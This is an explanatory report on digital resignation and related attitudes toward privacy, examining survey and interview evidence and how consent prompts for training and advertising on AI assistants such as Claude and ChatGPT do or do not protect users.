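# Digital resignation and consent-based safeguards on AI assistants

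## What is digital resignation, and what does a consent safeguard assume?

People experience digital resignation when they want control over what companies know about them but believe they cannot have it. A typical case might be a woman who uses an AI assistant every day for work and private questions. She knows the company may train future models on her chats or use them to choose advertisements, and she dislikes both. When new terms appear, she clicks "accept" and carries on.

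Users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, saw a window of this kind in 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to accept new terms and choose whether the company could train models on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anyone who allowed training also allowed Anthropic to keep the chats for five years instead of 30 days. Users could accept the terms and still refuse training, but The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* described a prominent black "Accept" button and a small training toggle that was on by default, so a user who quickly clicked "Accept" agreed to both.

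The window is a consent-based safeguard, a protection that works only if the user reads, chooses or acts. Settings menus are also consent-based safeguards, and so are disclosures, which are notices that tell the user something, such as that a company has paid for a recommendation. Many of the protections on AI assistants take one of these forms. The window did not protect the woman in the example, although she knew what was at stake and minded.

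### Resignation and its neighbours

The term comes from *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019), which describes resignation as a rational response to surveillance by companies, and one that routine corporate practices encourage. Under its definition, a resigned person wants control but feels unable to get it. Someone who doesn't want control is merely indifferent, while someone who wants it and feels able to get it would presumably change the setting. The definition applies whether or not the resigned person is right that she can't get control.

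Researchers developed this idea and several similar ones while trying to explain the "privacy paradox", in which people report strong concern about privacy but do little to protect it. Older explanations held that people weigh the benefits of a service against its risks, trust the company, or do not understand the danger. Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016), in *Privacy cynicism*, thought all of these explanations were incomplete. They saw little evidence that users trust the services that hold their data, and persistently high concern is hard to reconcile with simple unawareness.

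Hoffmann and colleagues propose privacy cynicism, an attitude of uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust toward the way online services handle personal data, which makes protecting oneself seem futile. Unlike resignation, it is directed at the company and its motives. It also has a different function: they describe it as a coping mechanism that lets worried people use a service without feeling that they contradict themselves. *Data capitalism and the user* (Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini) later added resignation to the definition.

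Privacy fatigue is weariness with managing one's data. Choi, Park and Jung (2018), in *The role of privacy fatigue in online privacy behavior*, drew on burnout research to describe two dimensions of privacy fatigue, emotional exhaustion and cynicism. A tired user may still believe that control is possible but lack the energy to adjust more settings.

The term "privacy apathy" is misleading. In *What Can I Really Do?*, Hargittai and Marwick (2016) report on focus groups with 40 American students aged 19 to 35. The students cared about privacy, and virtually all of them took some steps to protect it, but they regarded violations as inevitable. Hargittai and Marwick call this "resigned pragmatism", which differs from outright resignation mainly in how much people still do to protect their privacy.

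Surveillance realism describes a society more than a single user. In *The Advent of Surveillance Realism*, Dencik and Cable (2017) studied British reactions to Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by intelligence agencies. They use the term for a condition in which people are uneasy about surveillance by states and companies but also see it as normal, so they struggle to imagine an alternative.

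These concepts overlap. Choi and colleagues treat cynicism as one of two components of fatigue. In a later book chapter, *Privacy cynicism*, Lutz and Hoffmann treat resignation as one of four dimensions of cynicism, but still describe cynicism as distinct from fatigue, apathy and surveillance realism. A questionnaire that measures one of these concepts will probably pick up some of the others. The differences still matter when designing safeguards. Fewer prompts might help a user who is tired of them, but they give a mistrustful user no new reason to believe that the company will honour her answer.

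### Five steps from prompt to protection

For a consent-based safeguard to protect anyone, five things have to happen in order.

1. The user notices that there is a choice. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) reports a small study in which no participant looked for the chatbot's built-in controls over training and memory until the researchers added a panel that displayed them.
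2. The user understands what the choice covers. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Neglect to Resignation*, followed 31 smartphone users in China through interviews in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. One of them had assumed that apps left the microphone and photo library alone when not in use, and learned otherwise from an access log.
3. The user judges whether she wants the data use, given what she gets in return.
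4. The user acts on that judgement. This can have a price. In OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company offers people on the free plan a way to opt out of advertisements, in exchange for fewer free messages per day.
5. The action has an effect. It may not. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) quotes a user who complained that there seemed to be "no way to fully delete all chats with a bot".

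Ignorance stops this sequence at noticing or understanding. A person who has never heard that companies train models on chats cannot judge the practice. The obvious remedy is better notices, which are what most people mean when they call for transparency.

Digital resignation keeps users from acting on their own judgment. A resigned user has seen the prompt, knows roughly what it is about and has decided that she does not want what it offers, but she does nothing because she expects acting to have no effect. More information about the data use will not help her much, because she has already made up her mind about it.

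Her expectation may be correct, depending on the product. Fortune (2025) reported Meta's announcement that, from December 16 of that year, conversations with its assistant would help determine which ads and recommendations people see, with no way to opt out except not using the assistant. A Meta user who thinks that no setting will keep her chats out of advertising is therefore right. If she carries that resignation over to Claude and assumes that no setting will keep her chats out of training, she is mistaken by Anthropic's account, because a toggle decides whether the company trains on them. She then gives up a protection she could have had with one extra click.

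The habit can also spread back to the earlier steps. In Route Fifty's *Why people don't demand data privacy*, Rohan Grover and Josh Widera write that many people now hit "accept" by instinct, whatever the policy says. They call the underlying state "data disaffection", an intentional numbness that people adopt to get by, and distinguish it from not caring. Someone in this state may no longer read the prompt at all because she has given up, though to an observer she looks ignorant.

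People sometimes still act on their judgments about privacy. One woman in Hargittai and Marwick's focus groups used her browser's private mode even though she didn't know how much it helped, because "it is an easy thing for me to do, so I'll do that".

### Four users, one click

Resigned users are not the only people who click "accept". At least four kinds of user do, and they have little else in common.

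| User | Objects to the data use? | Expects refusal to work? | What might change the click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Has not considered it | Has not considered it | Clear information |
| Indifferent | No | Has no reason to ask | Little, unless the stakes rise |
| Finds the trade fair | Not at this price | Often yes | A worse deal, or a better one elsewhere |
| Resigned | Yes | No | Proof that refusal works |

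All four appear in the interviews by Meng and colleagues. One participant, whom they class as lacking even a basic understanding of privacy, asked in 2014, "I am just an ordinary person, what privacy is there to speak of". Another showed little interest in privacy in all four rounds. A third was glad to give a social app access to a contact list because the app could not otherwise suggest acquaintances. One participant with a technical background was resigned from the start, agreeing that phones leak private information and concluding that the problem had no solution.

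These people look alike from outside because none of them refuses, and a click records only that. To see how they differ, let *v* be the value a user places on keeping her chats out of training or advertising, *p* the probability she gives to refusal actually working, and *c* what she gives up by refusing, in effort, money or service. She has reason to refuse when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. For the indifferent user, *v* is near zero. The user who finds the trade fair may care a good deal about her chats, but she would lose a service she values more, so *c* is high. The resigned user has a high *v* but a *p* near zero, so *p* × *v* is also small. The unaware user never makes this comparison.

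The same person can accept data collection for different reasons at different times. One participant in the Chinese study thought in 2014 that it was reasonable for a phone to have access to photos and audio. By 2017 the participant suspected apps of stealing data and was looking for ways to stop them, and by 2020 was switching permissions off. In 2023 the participant said, "now I basically do nothing, because it cannot be solved at all". A record of this person's choices might look much the same in 2014 and 2023, though the opinion behind them had reversed. Of the 25 people who completed all four rounds, 20 went through a similar sequence. The researchers recruited partly through their own social networks, so that share is weak evidence of how common the pattern is elsewhere.

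Real people also fit the table imperfectly. The participant just described found access reasonable in 2014 partly because they could not think of a security problem, so that judgement falls somewhere between a fair trade and a lack of awareness. A 20-year-old in Hargittai and Marwick's groups said she was "sort of like apathetic" about the fine print because she did not know the worst that could happen. Information might well change her apathy, since it came from not knowing the risks.

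An older classification of privacy attitudes shows how easily resigned people are overlooked. Between 1978 and 2004, the privacy scholar Alan Westin ran more than 30 surveys of Americans and sorted people into "fundamentalists", who worry about privacy and are willing to protect it, "pragmatists", who weigh risks against benefits, and the "unconcerned". This scheme has no category for someone who worries a great deal but does nothing, and anyone who judged her by her conduct would class her as a pragmatist or unconcerned. Hargittai and Marwick describe a 2001 experiment in which even Westin's fundamentalists gave highly personal information to a shopping chatbot that had no good reason to ask for it, so disclosure was a poor guide to attitudes long before current AI assistants existed.

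Companies nonetheless treat behaviour as a sign of approval. In March 2026 OpenAI described the early results of its advertising test as encouraging, citing, among other things, how rarely users dismissed the ads. Users might rarely dismiss ads because they do not mind them, or because they see no point in dismissing them. OpenAI also reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust. This is better evidence because it concerns attitudes, but a user who already expected little of the company would have no reason to lower her rating.

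### Use of data and influence on choices

"Accept" can cover two different things. A company may ask to use what a user has typed, for training or for choosing advertisements. It may also ask, openly or in effect, for a chance to influence what she later chooses or believes. This report uses "steering" to mean influence toward an end that someone else has set, whether or not the user knows of it.

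In its advertising policy, OpenAI makes separate promises about data and influence, and a company could keep either one while breaking the other. On data, OpenAI promises that advertisers never see a person's chats and receive only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI itself does use the chats. During the test, it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier interactions with ads. On influence, it promises that ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers and that they are labeled and visually separate from the answer.

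Using personal data and steering people can also occur separately. Training a model on someone's chats uses her data without pushing her toward anything. An assistant that recommended a sponsor's mattress to every customer would steer all of them without using any personal data. Advertising usually combines the two, and assistants are an attractive place to advertise. OpenAI says ads in ChatGPT can be useful partly because people often use it while comparing options or working toward a decision.

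The five steps look harder for steering than for data use. A company can ask once, in a window, about training, and the answer can hold for every later chat. Steering could happen in any answer, and the user has no unsteered version to compare it with, so she may fail at the first step however alert she is. The controls also don't match the two concerns exactly, since a user who switches off ad personalisation limits the data behind the ads but still sees ads.

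Most research on resignation concerns data. Draper and Turow define it by what companies know about people, and the definitions of cynicism and fatigue likewise refer to the handling of personal data. The Nordic Centre for Internet and Society's *Special theme in Big Data & Society on Digital Resignation* lists ten recent papers that still centre on data and surveillance, not on influence over people's choices. Their subjects include encrypted messaging among abortion activists, data collection by welfare states and compulsory location disclosure on the Chinese platform Weibo.

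That leaves a gap for AI assistants. A person may have given up on keeping her chats private and still trust the assistant's advice to be honest, so findings about resignation over privacy can't be assumed to apply to trust in advice. Psychologists and marketing scholars separately study persuasion knowledge, which is what people know about who is trying to persuade them, why and how, and about ways to cope with it.

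## How many people are resigned, and do they behave differently?

*Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports that 74% of American internet users were resigned in 2022. Its method comes from *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015), which counted a person as resigned if she agreed both that she wanted a say in what marketers could find out about her online and that she had "come to accept" having little such control. Interviewers mixed the two statements with four others in random order so that people would not notice the connection.

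The 2015 survey reached 1,506 adult internet users by telephone. The 2022 survey covered 2,014, nearly all of whom answered on the web.

| Share of respondents | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Want control: agree | 84% | 91% |
| Want control: strongly agree | 61% | 60% |
| Have little control: agree | 65% | 79% |
| Have little control: strongly agree | 31% | 26% |
| Agree with both (resigned) | 58% | 74% |

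*Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes the 16-point rise as a large uptick in resignation. Sampling error cannot explain a rise that size, since each survey has a margin of about three points. But the survey also moved from telephone interviews to a web form, which could push people toward milder answers without any change in their opinions. The whole increase came from people who agreed mildly that they have little control. Strong agreement fell, and strong disagreement fell from 18% to 5%.

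The wording may also have changed. In the 2023 report, Turow and colleagues quote the second statement with "come to believe" in their results but "come to accept" in their explanation of the measure. If respondents saw "believe", they agreed to something weaker, because a person can believe that she has little control without accepting it. Resignation probably rose, but it is hard to say by how much.

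Another problem with the 74% figure is that it mostly measures how many people feel they lack control. Nearly everyone wants control, so the first statement excludes very few people, and almost anyone who feels they have little control counts as resigned.

Having little control is also different from having none. In the 2022 survey, 46% agreed that it makes no difference whether one tries to protect one's data online. 80% thought it naive to expect to protect their data reliably, including 73% of the people who said that trying does make a difference. Many Americans apparently think privacy protection is unreliable but still worth some effort. If resignation means wanting control and thinking that effort is pointless, at most 46% of the sample were resigned. This stricter definition is closer to the user in the previous section who sees almost no chance that refusing will work.

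Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023) also found that most American adults surveyed that May were concerned about how companies use their information and felt they had little control over it. There is little doubt, then, that the feeling is common, at least in the United States, though the exact share depends heavily on the question asked.

### Who is resigned?

The resigned and the uninformed overlap heavily, even though they seem to need different remedies. In 2022 Turow and colleagues also gave people 17 true-or-false statements about data practices and the law, and 77% got nine or fewer right, which the researchers graded as a fail. Of the whole sample, 57% were resigned and failed the test, while 17% were resigned and passed, so about three quarters of resigned Americans were badly informed.

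People who knew more did not seem less likely to be resigned. By the same figures, 74% of those who failed were resigned, compared with 77% of those who passed. In 2015, Turow and colleagues found that people who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned. Teaching resigned people how companies use their data might correct their mistakes about the law, but these figures give no reason to expect it to make them feel more capable.

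Resignation also varies between social groups, though most people in every group listed in the 2022 report were resigned. The rate was 84% among people with more than a bachelor's degree and 70% among those with a high school education or less. It was 82% among people earning $100,000 or more and 65% among those earning $30,000 or less. White Americans (78%) were resigned more often than Asian Americans (68%) or Black Americans (62%). The rate was 80% among people over 75 and 69% among those aged 18 to 35, and it did not differ between men and women. The 2015 survey found similar gaps by race and education but none by age.

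In the American surveys, people with more money and education tend to be more resigned, which is surprising. Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini argue in *Inequalities in privacy cynicism* that interpersonal, cultural, technological, economic and political constraints limit what users can do and so contribute to cynicism. People with less money and education presumably face more of these constraints, so one might expect them to be the most resigned.

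One possible reason is that people with higher incomes and more education tend to know more about data collection, and so may be more aware of how little they can do about it. Another is that the measure counts people as resigned only if they want control, so a group in which fewer people want it will have a lower rate. A low rate doesn't establish that a group actually has more control. The published figures also break the results down by only one characteristic at a time, so they cannot separate the effect of income from that of education, age or race.

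### What the other scales measure

Outside the Annenberg surveys, researchers usually measure the related attitudes described in the previous section, using several questions for each. Choi and colleagues surveyed 324 internet users and found that privacy fatigue was more strongly related to privacy behaviour than privacy concern was, although most earlier research had treated concern as the main factor.

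Lutz and colleagues surveyed 1,008 people in Germany in 2017 and measured four dimensions of cynicism separately: mistrust, uncertainty, powerlessness and resignation. Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026) report in *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media* that resignation was the only one of the four that went with less protective behaviour in the German research. The German respondents also did not regard protection as entirely futile.

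"Resignation" means something slightly different in the German research than in the Annenberg surveys. Wang and colleagues note that the German resignation questions closely resemble the three that Choi and colleagues use to measure cynicism, one of which is "I am not particularly motivated to protect my private information online". That statement doesn't mention wanting control or lacking it, so someone who has never cared about privacy might agree with it, as might someone who is resigned.

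Indifferent people do seem to score highly on these questions. Wang and colleagues used them in a survey of 1,398 American social media users. People with higher cynicism scores were slightly less concerned about privacy, saw more benefit in sharing information with companies, and were more confident that they could avoid tracking by advertisers and governments. The correlation between cynicism and this confidence was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Someone resigned in the Annenberg sense should show nearly the opposite profile.

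The question about motivation causes a second problem. We would expect people who say they are unmotivated to protect their privacy to report protecting it less often. A finding that "cynical" people protect themselves less may therefore tell us little about whether a sense of futility holds them back.

### Do resigned people protect themselves less?

The Annenberg surveys avoid that problem because their two statements do not mention effort or motivation. They also included a hypothetical test of behaviour. Interviewers asked people whether they would accept discounts from their usual supermarket in exchange for letting it collect information about all their grocery purchases. In 2015, 43% said they would.

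Turow and colleagues found that 57% of those who accepted the discount were resigned, while only 32% believed in principle that such trades are fair. They concluded that people who give up data are more likely to do so while resigned than after weighing costs and benefits, and they offered resignation as the reason many people appear to trade their data for benefits. The first claim is sound as a description. But 58% of the whole sample was resigned, so resigned people were no more common among those who took the discount than in the sample overall. Calculations from the published percentages show that about 42% of resigned people accepted, compared with about 44% of everyone else.

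Believing in trade-offs made a much larger difference. By the same arithmetic, about 66% of the people who thought such trades fair accepted the discount, against 37% of those who did not. Similarly, Turow and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 between belief in trade-offs and accepting various versions of the offer, and of −0.01 between resignation and accepting them. Their survey is good evidence that people who hand over data often do not approve of the exchange, but it does little to show that resignation makes them hand it over.

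The result was different in 2022, when 47% accepted the discount. Of those who accepted, 81% were resigned, compared with 74% of the whole sample, so roughly half of resigned people accepted, against about a third of the rest. Resignation may have become more closely tied to giving up data, or the change in survey method may have affected the result. The groups also overlap more than the contrast between resignation and fair trade suggests, since a person can want more control over their data, doubt they will get it and still consider a discount decent payment. Half of those who accepted believed in trade-offs, so at least 31% of those who accepted must have been both resigned and in favour of trading data for benefits.

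Other researchers have asked people directly about protecting their privacy. The largest American survey to support the claim that resigned people protect themselves less is *Privacy Cynicism and its Role in Privacy Decision-Making* (2024), by van Ooijen, Segijn and Opree. In their national sample of 993 people, more cynical respondents reported less protective behaviour. The German finding on resignation is consistent with this.

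Wang and colleagues found almost no relationship between cynicism and how often people used protective strategies on social media. They separated protection against other users, such as limiting who sees a post, from protection against institutions, such as avoiding posts that might cause trouble with the authorities. Cynicism had a very small positive correlation with protection against other users (0.08) and effectively none with protection against institutions (−0.02). Both Wang's team and van Ooijen and colleagues used the scale from Choi and colleagues, so a different questionnaire for cynicism does not explain why their results disagree. Part of the reason may be that Wang and colleagues studied social media users from a commercial survey panel and asked about behaviours specific to social media.

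Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 787 social media users in China, aged 20 to 59, for *Privacy threats versus trust*. They found that people with more privacy fatigue intended to disclose less about themselves (standardised coefficient −0.133). A person whose fatigue was one standard deviation higher than another's would score about an eighth of a standard deviation lower on intention to disclose, if the two were alike on the other factors in the model. Concern had a stronger negative relationship with intention to disclose (−0.257), and trust in social media had a positive one (0.313).

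The coefficient should have been positive if fatigue made people stop caring what they reveal. Perhaps tired users protect themselves in the easiest way available, by saying less, which doesn't require them to find a settings menu or trust a company to honour a request. If so, "protecting oneself less" is too broad a description, because a person could leave every setting untouched and still become more guarded about what she types.

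The Chinese result has its own weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. They recruited by asking respondents to pass the questionnaire on to people they knew, though they adjusted for this by keeping the mix of ages and genders close to national figures. Fatigue also explained only a small part of the variation in intentions.

*Taking Stock of Social Media Privacy*, a meta-analysis, pools 79 studies from 2016 to 2025 with 51,086 respondents in total, so its results are steadier than a single study's, though it covers slightly different attitudes. People who trusted social media were the most likely to use it and to disclose things about themselves. Feeling in control and being concerned were both associated with more targeted privacy behaviour. The result for control indirectly supports the idea that resigned people do less, since by definition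 they feel they lack control. But they also want control, and many of them are presumably concerned, which would lead them to do more. An average across all users doesn't show which effect is stronger in resigned people.

### The dispute over the privacy paradox

Some researchers doubt that the privacy paradox, the gap between concern and behaviour, exists at all.

*A meta-analysis to explore privacy cognition and information disclosure of internet users* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2020) appeared to support the privacy paradox. It combined 104 studies with 42,256 people and concluded that privacy concern had no significant effect on what people actually disclose. Dienlin and Sun (2021) re-examined the published numbers in *Does the privacy paradox exist?* and rejected this conclusion.

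Some of Dienlin and Sun's criticism concerns plain errors. Yu and colleagues had compared two statistical models of how concern, perceived risk, intentions and behaviour are connected. One model included a direct link from concern to behaviour, and the other left it out. On a measure of how badly a model fits the data, where lower is better, they reported 0.368 with the link and 0.008 without it, which appeared to support the paradox. But the model with the link connects every variable to every other, so it must reproduce the observed correlations perfectly and score 0. When Dienlin and Sun reran the analysis, they got 0 for that model and 0.08 for the other.

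A more basic objection is that Yu and colleagues tested only the direct effect of concern on disclosure. Concern might instead work indirectly, by reducing people's intention to disclose. If it works mainly that way, their test excluded most of the effect. In their data, the overall correlation between concern and disclosure was −0.063 (95% confidence interval −0.120 to −0.005), so more concerned people disclosed slightly less. The correlation is tiny but statistically significant by the usual standard.

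A non-significant result would not have established the paradox, since a study can also miss a real effect because its data are too noisy. Dienlin and Sun suggest deciding in advance which correlations are too small to matter, and as an illustration they treat anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as no relationship. The interval from Yu and colleagues lies partly inside that range, so this test doesn't settle whether the paradox exists, although the data rule out the stronger version in which worried people share more. Another meta-analysis, from 2017, found a correlation of −0.13 with an interval from −0.18 to −0.07, which is entirely outside the range and counts against the paradox.

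Dienlin and Sun acknowledge that their reanalysis is limited because Yu and colleagues did not publish the results of the individual studies, so nobody outside that team could check how it had selected and combined them. Dienlin also discloses that most of his earlier studies found evidence against the paradox.

On balance, the strict version of the paradox, in which concern and behaviour are unrelated, looks wrong. Wang and colleagues also found positive relationships, with standardised coefficients of 0.22 for protection against other users and 0.24 for protection against institutions. They matched each type of concern to the corresponding behaviour. Earlier studies often used a general question about online privacy to predict something as specific as posting under one's real name, so a weak relationship in those studies is unsurprising.

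These relationships are modest, though. A correlation of −0.13 means that differences in concern account for less than 2% of the differences in how much people share, which leaves plenty of room for other influences, possibly including resignation. Single coefficients in this field also deserve some caution. Masur and Ranzini closely repeated three well-known studies, including one on the paradox, in *Privacy calculus, privacy paradox, and context collapse*. About two thirds of the original effects were again significant and in the same direction, but only 32.5% replicated exactly.

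If resignation helps explain the gap, concern should lead to less action among resigned people than among others. Van Ooijen and colleagues found a similar pattern with cynicism. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, feeling vulnerable to data breaches went with more self-protection among less cynical people and less among more cynical people. Wang's team predicted the same pattern for concern, but found that the link between concern and protection was slightly stronger among cynical people, for both kinds of protection. The results of these two American surveys conflict, so it is too early to say that cynicism stops worried people from acting.

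Wang and colleagues suggest that whether people believe protective measures work may matter more. They cite earlier research in which people who thought the measures were effective were more likely to protect themselves, while confidence in their own ability to use them made no such difference. This fits the account of resignation in the previous section.

### Does resignation cause people to do less?

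Almost all of these surveys questioned people only once and relied on self-reports of what they do or would do. If resigned people do report protecting their privacy less, they may have given up and stopped trying. Or they may never have bothered with privacy settings and later decided the settings were useless, because that is more comfortable than admitting neglect. This second explanation is quite plausible if cynicism is a coping mechanism, as Hoffmann and colleagues propose.

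A third factor could also cause both resignation and inaction. A person with two jobs may have no time to adjust settings and may feel powerless for much the same reason. In the 2022 Annenberg survey, 73% said they lacked the time to keep up with ways of controlling what companies know about them. Wang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education and income, but researchers can't adjust for factors they haven't measured.

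A weak correlation between resignation and protective behavior is also hard to interpret. Some people become resigned because they tried hard to protect themselves and failed. If they keep a few old habits, such as blocking cookies, a survey will record them as both resigned and fairly protective. They could offset others who stopped protecting themselves altogether, leaving a correlation near zero even though resignation had changed what many people do.

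Self-reports can also be inaccurate. People forget which settings they changed, and some may exaggerate their efforts because protecting one's data sounds responsible. If resigned people feel less need to sound responsible, they will report doing less than others even when they behave the same way.

Following the same people over time helps with some of this. Wang and colleagues describe a three-round survey in which people who became more concerned also shared less than before. Fixed differences between cautious and careless people can't as easily explain that result. The surveys of resignation lack this kind of evidence. The Chinese interviews from the previous section do follow the same people, and in them resignation usually came after attempts to stay in control.

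## Why do people give up?

Of the 25 people who took part in every round of the Chinese interviews, 20 gave up on privacy only after trying to protect it. In each round, Meng and colleagues asked participants which apps they used, what information they considered private, what they did to protect it and what made that difficult.

### From acceptance to inaction

One of the 20 was a 35-year-old chef when the study began. In 2014 he found it "very reasonable" for apps to ask for his location, since a map was useless without it. By 2017 he had doubts about some of the data collection. In 2020 he was optimistic, saying there were many strategies to choose from and that blocking voice access alone made things "a lot safer". By 2023 he was using AI on his phone. He had tried typing some questions instead of speaking them, because he was afraid the AI would learn too much. He soon stopped, saying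 that compared with everything AI already collected about him, "one less voice message really makes no difference".

The others had similar experiences. In 2014 they generally treated a permission request as one more step in getting an app to work, though not all of them were happy about it. An accountant disliked giving a verification code to a banking app but could not withdraw money without doing so.

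Their views changed when they saw signs of tracking. A designer looked at fishing gear in one app, and a minute later another app recommended fishing rods. Some noticed the light that comes on when an app is recording. A few had worse experiences. The police came looking for one teacher after someone used her identity details to take out a mortgage.

In the 2017 and 2020 interviews, 16 people described holding back in public, for example by avoiding sensitive topics in comment sections. Thirteen had tried to make the platforms' profiles of them less accurate by browsing unrelated content, deleting their search history or reinstalling apps. About two thirds changed permissions or other settings.

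These efforts were tiring, and people could rarely tell whether they worked. One woman could control what she clicked on, but then realised that the algorithm also seemed to use the time she spent on each page. By 2023 AI had added new worries to the old ones. One farmer found it exhausting to try to keep location services off, avoid tapping on recommendations by accident and watch what he said to his voice assistant.

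Meng and colleagues use the term "cumulative infrastructure exposure" for the process in which people learn, years later, that permissions they gave for one purpose may also feed a profile of them. They expect this to produce resignation only when companies' apparent ability to use data grows faster than users' ability to do anything about it. On this account, making data collection more visible can have opposite effects at different times. The recording lights and access logs first prompted people to change their settings, but gave them no control over what a company inferred from the data it already had. The researchers therefore propose tools that control inferences as well as access.

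### The people who did not fit

Three of the 25 were still actively protecting themselves in 2023. One was a doctoral student who believed she could learn how AI worked and leave her phone behind for a while when it mattered, and another was the teacher whose identity had been stolen. The third, the accountant, kept switching permissions off and on, did without many functions and felt "just one step away from breaking down". All three described their efforts as a considerable burden, so their persistence does not show that the others gave up too easily.

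One woman showed little interest in privacy in any round. She was a sex worker and later a cleaner, and in both jobs she needed to be visible on platforms to find clients. "I do not really have room to worry about privacy on top of that," she said. Her reason suggests that protecting herself would also have cost her income, though a survey might class her as indifferent.

Resigned participants in this study did much less to protect their privacy, but they seldom did nothing. Even the one who was resigned from the start, a programmer, spoke in 2023 of "doing what little one can". Some of the 20 people who fitted the main pattern also still took a few precautions. One man had basically stopped worrying about privacy but still would not upload particularly important things.

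The study is unusually long but small, and six people dropped out. The researchers later reached four of them, whose attitudes had moved in much the same direction as everyone else's, so dropouts probably don't explain the pattern. Returning to the same people for nine years may have made them think more about privacy or encouraged them to tell a tidier story. To limit the second problem, the researchers relied more on what people said in each round than on what they remembered later.

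It is also hard to tell how much AI contributed to resignation. The researchers placed people in the final stage only if they both said that newer technology had made privacy more complicated and judged the usual precautions largely ineffective, so the definition itself linked new technology to resignation. An engineer had reached a similar conclusion in 2020, before AI assistants became common: "We can never win against technology."

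In China, a few "super-apps" combine messaging, payments, transport and identity checks, so leaving one can mean losing all of these. Meng and colleagues think this strongly affected interviewees' sense that they could not opt out, and that the feeling may be weaker elsewhere. The last interviews took place in 2023, before the choices about training and advertising described earlier in this report. The interviews also record what people believed their phones were doing, which may differ from what the phones did.

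### Do companies encourage resignation?

Draper and Turow put much of the responsibility on companies, which benefit when users feel helpless. They name four practices that encourage the feeling: placation, diversion, jargon and misnaming.

A single consent screen can combine placation, jargon and diversion. The Irish Times (2025) describes a typical one, which opens with "We care about your privacy". This placates users without necessarily changing what the company collects. The screen then uses phrases such as "legitimate interests" and "audience measurement", which are jargon to most readers. The button for managing preferences sits off to the side, while the button for accepting is larger and shinier. This layout diverts attention from the choice that would limit data collection.

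Companies can also divert people by offering them control that achieves little. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, summarise this part of Draper and Turow's argument as "diversionary offers of superficial control". Their own interviews with 16 American drivers include a possible example. Tesla's website has a menu for requesting a copy of one's data, but only one of the drivers, who lived in California, managed to get her records.

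The term "privacy policy" is the standard example of misnaming. In 2003, 57% of American internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects confidential. The figure was still 52% in a similar survey 11 years later, according to *Internet Privacy Public Opinion* (2014), a page by the American privacy group EPIC. Joseph Turow told Pew Research Center that many people never read the policy and assume from its name that it protects them. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) examined this misunderstanding in surveys from 2003 to 2015 and concluded that the usefulness of privacy policies needed reassessing.

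The 2022 survey discussed in the previous section asked a similar question. *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports that 56% did not know that a site with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission; 33% gave the wrong answer and 23% said they didn't know. The share who were misled, rather than unsure, may therefore have fallen since 2003, but the questions differ too much for a firm comparison. Facebook funded the survey through an unrestricted grant, but the results are unfavorable to the industry, so there is no obvious sign that the funding biased them.

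These practices may not all lead to resignation. Jargon and diversion could plausibly make people feel that protecting themselves is hopeless. Misnaming seems to do the reverse, at least at first, because someone who thinks a privacy policy keeps her data confidential has no reason to feel helpless. Placation may reassure her in the same way. She might become resigned later, when she discovers the truth and stops believing what companies tell her, but the surveys of privacy policies did not follow people long enough to show whether this happens.

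A similar problem arises when Perry and Ammari treat the 16 drivers they interviewed as examples of resignation. A resigned person wants more control, and many of these drivers apparently did not. Only three expressed any specific concern about privacy in their cars. One driver said about being worried, "Maybe I should be but I'm not." Trust in the manufacturer came up in 14 interviews.

The drivers show how one kind of data collection can make the next seem normal. In 15 of the interviews, people compared the car with phones and other digital services that already tracked them. Turow and colleagues worry about this process and predict that a future generation will take giving up personal data for granted. If so, resignation might turn into indifference, since people who have never expected control may stop wanting it.

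### Intent and effect

Showing that companies cultivate resignation requires evidence of both what their practices do to people and what the companies intended. The evidence about effects is better. Waldman (2018), in *Privacy, Notice, and Design*, found that the design of privacy policies can push users into bad decisions as easily as it can inform them. This supports the claim that presentation matters, but it doesn't show whether a particular company chose a confusing design on purpose, or whether the people who made bad decisions came to feel helpless.

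According to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, Turow says that "marketers know" about the misunderstanding of the term "privacy policy" and benefit from it. He has suggested "How We Use Your Data" as a more accurate label. If he is right, companies that keep the old label are knowingly profiting from a mistake, though they may not have set out to cause it. Regulators and lawyers also use the term, so a company may adopt it simply because everyone else does.

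The scholars Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum make the stronger claim that technology companies deliberately exploit people's weaknesses and keep them powerless, according to *Internet Privacy* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The review points to corporate secrecy, designs that encourage disclosure and contracts full of legal jargon. These practices serve the companies' interests, which gives some reason to suspect intent. But they could also arise without any intent to exploit people, if lawyers wrote the contracts to avoid lawsuits and designers kept whichever screen more people accepted.

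Internal records would be better evidence of a company's intent. Suppose a company tested two consent screens and chose the one with fewer refusals, even though its own research showed that users understood it less well. That would show that the company wanted agreement more than understanding, but it still might not have wanted anyone to feel helpless. Showing that would take something like a memo predicting that users would stop objecting after failing to find the setting a few times.

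Draper and Turow claim that routine practices encourage helplessness, which can happen even if nobody planned it. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, an article in the California Law Review, offers one explanation. When websites keep saying they "care about" privacy but leave people to opt out of tracking, people get used to the idea that privacy law amounts to companies managing people's data.

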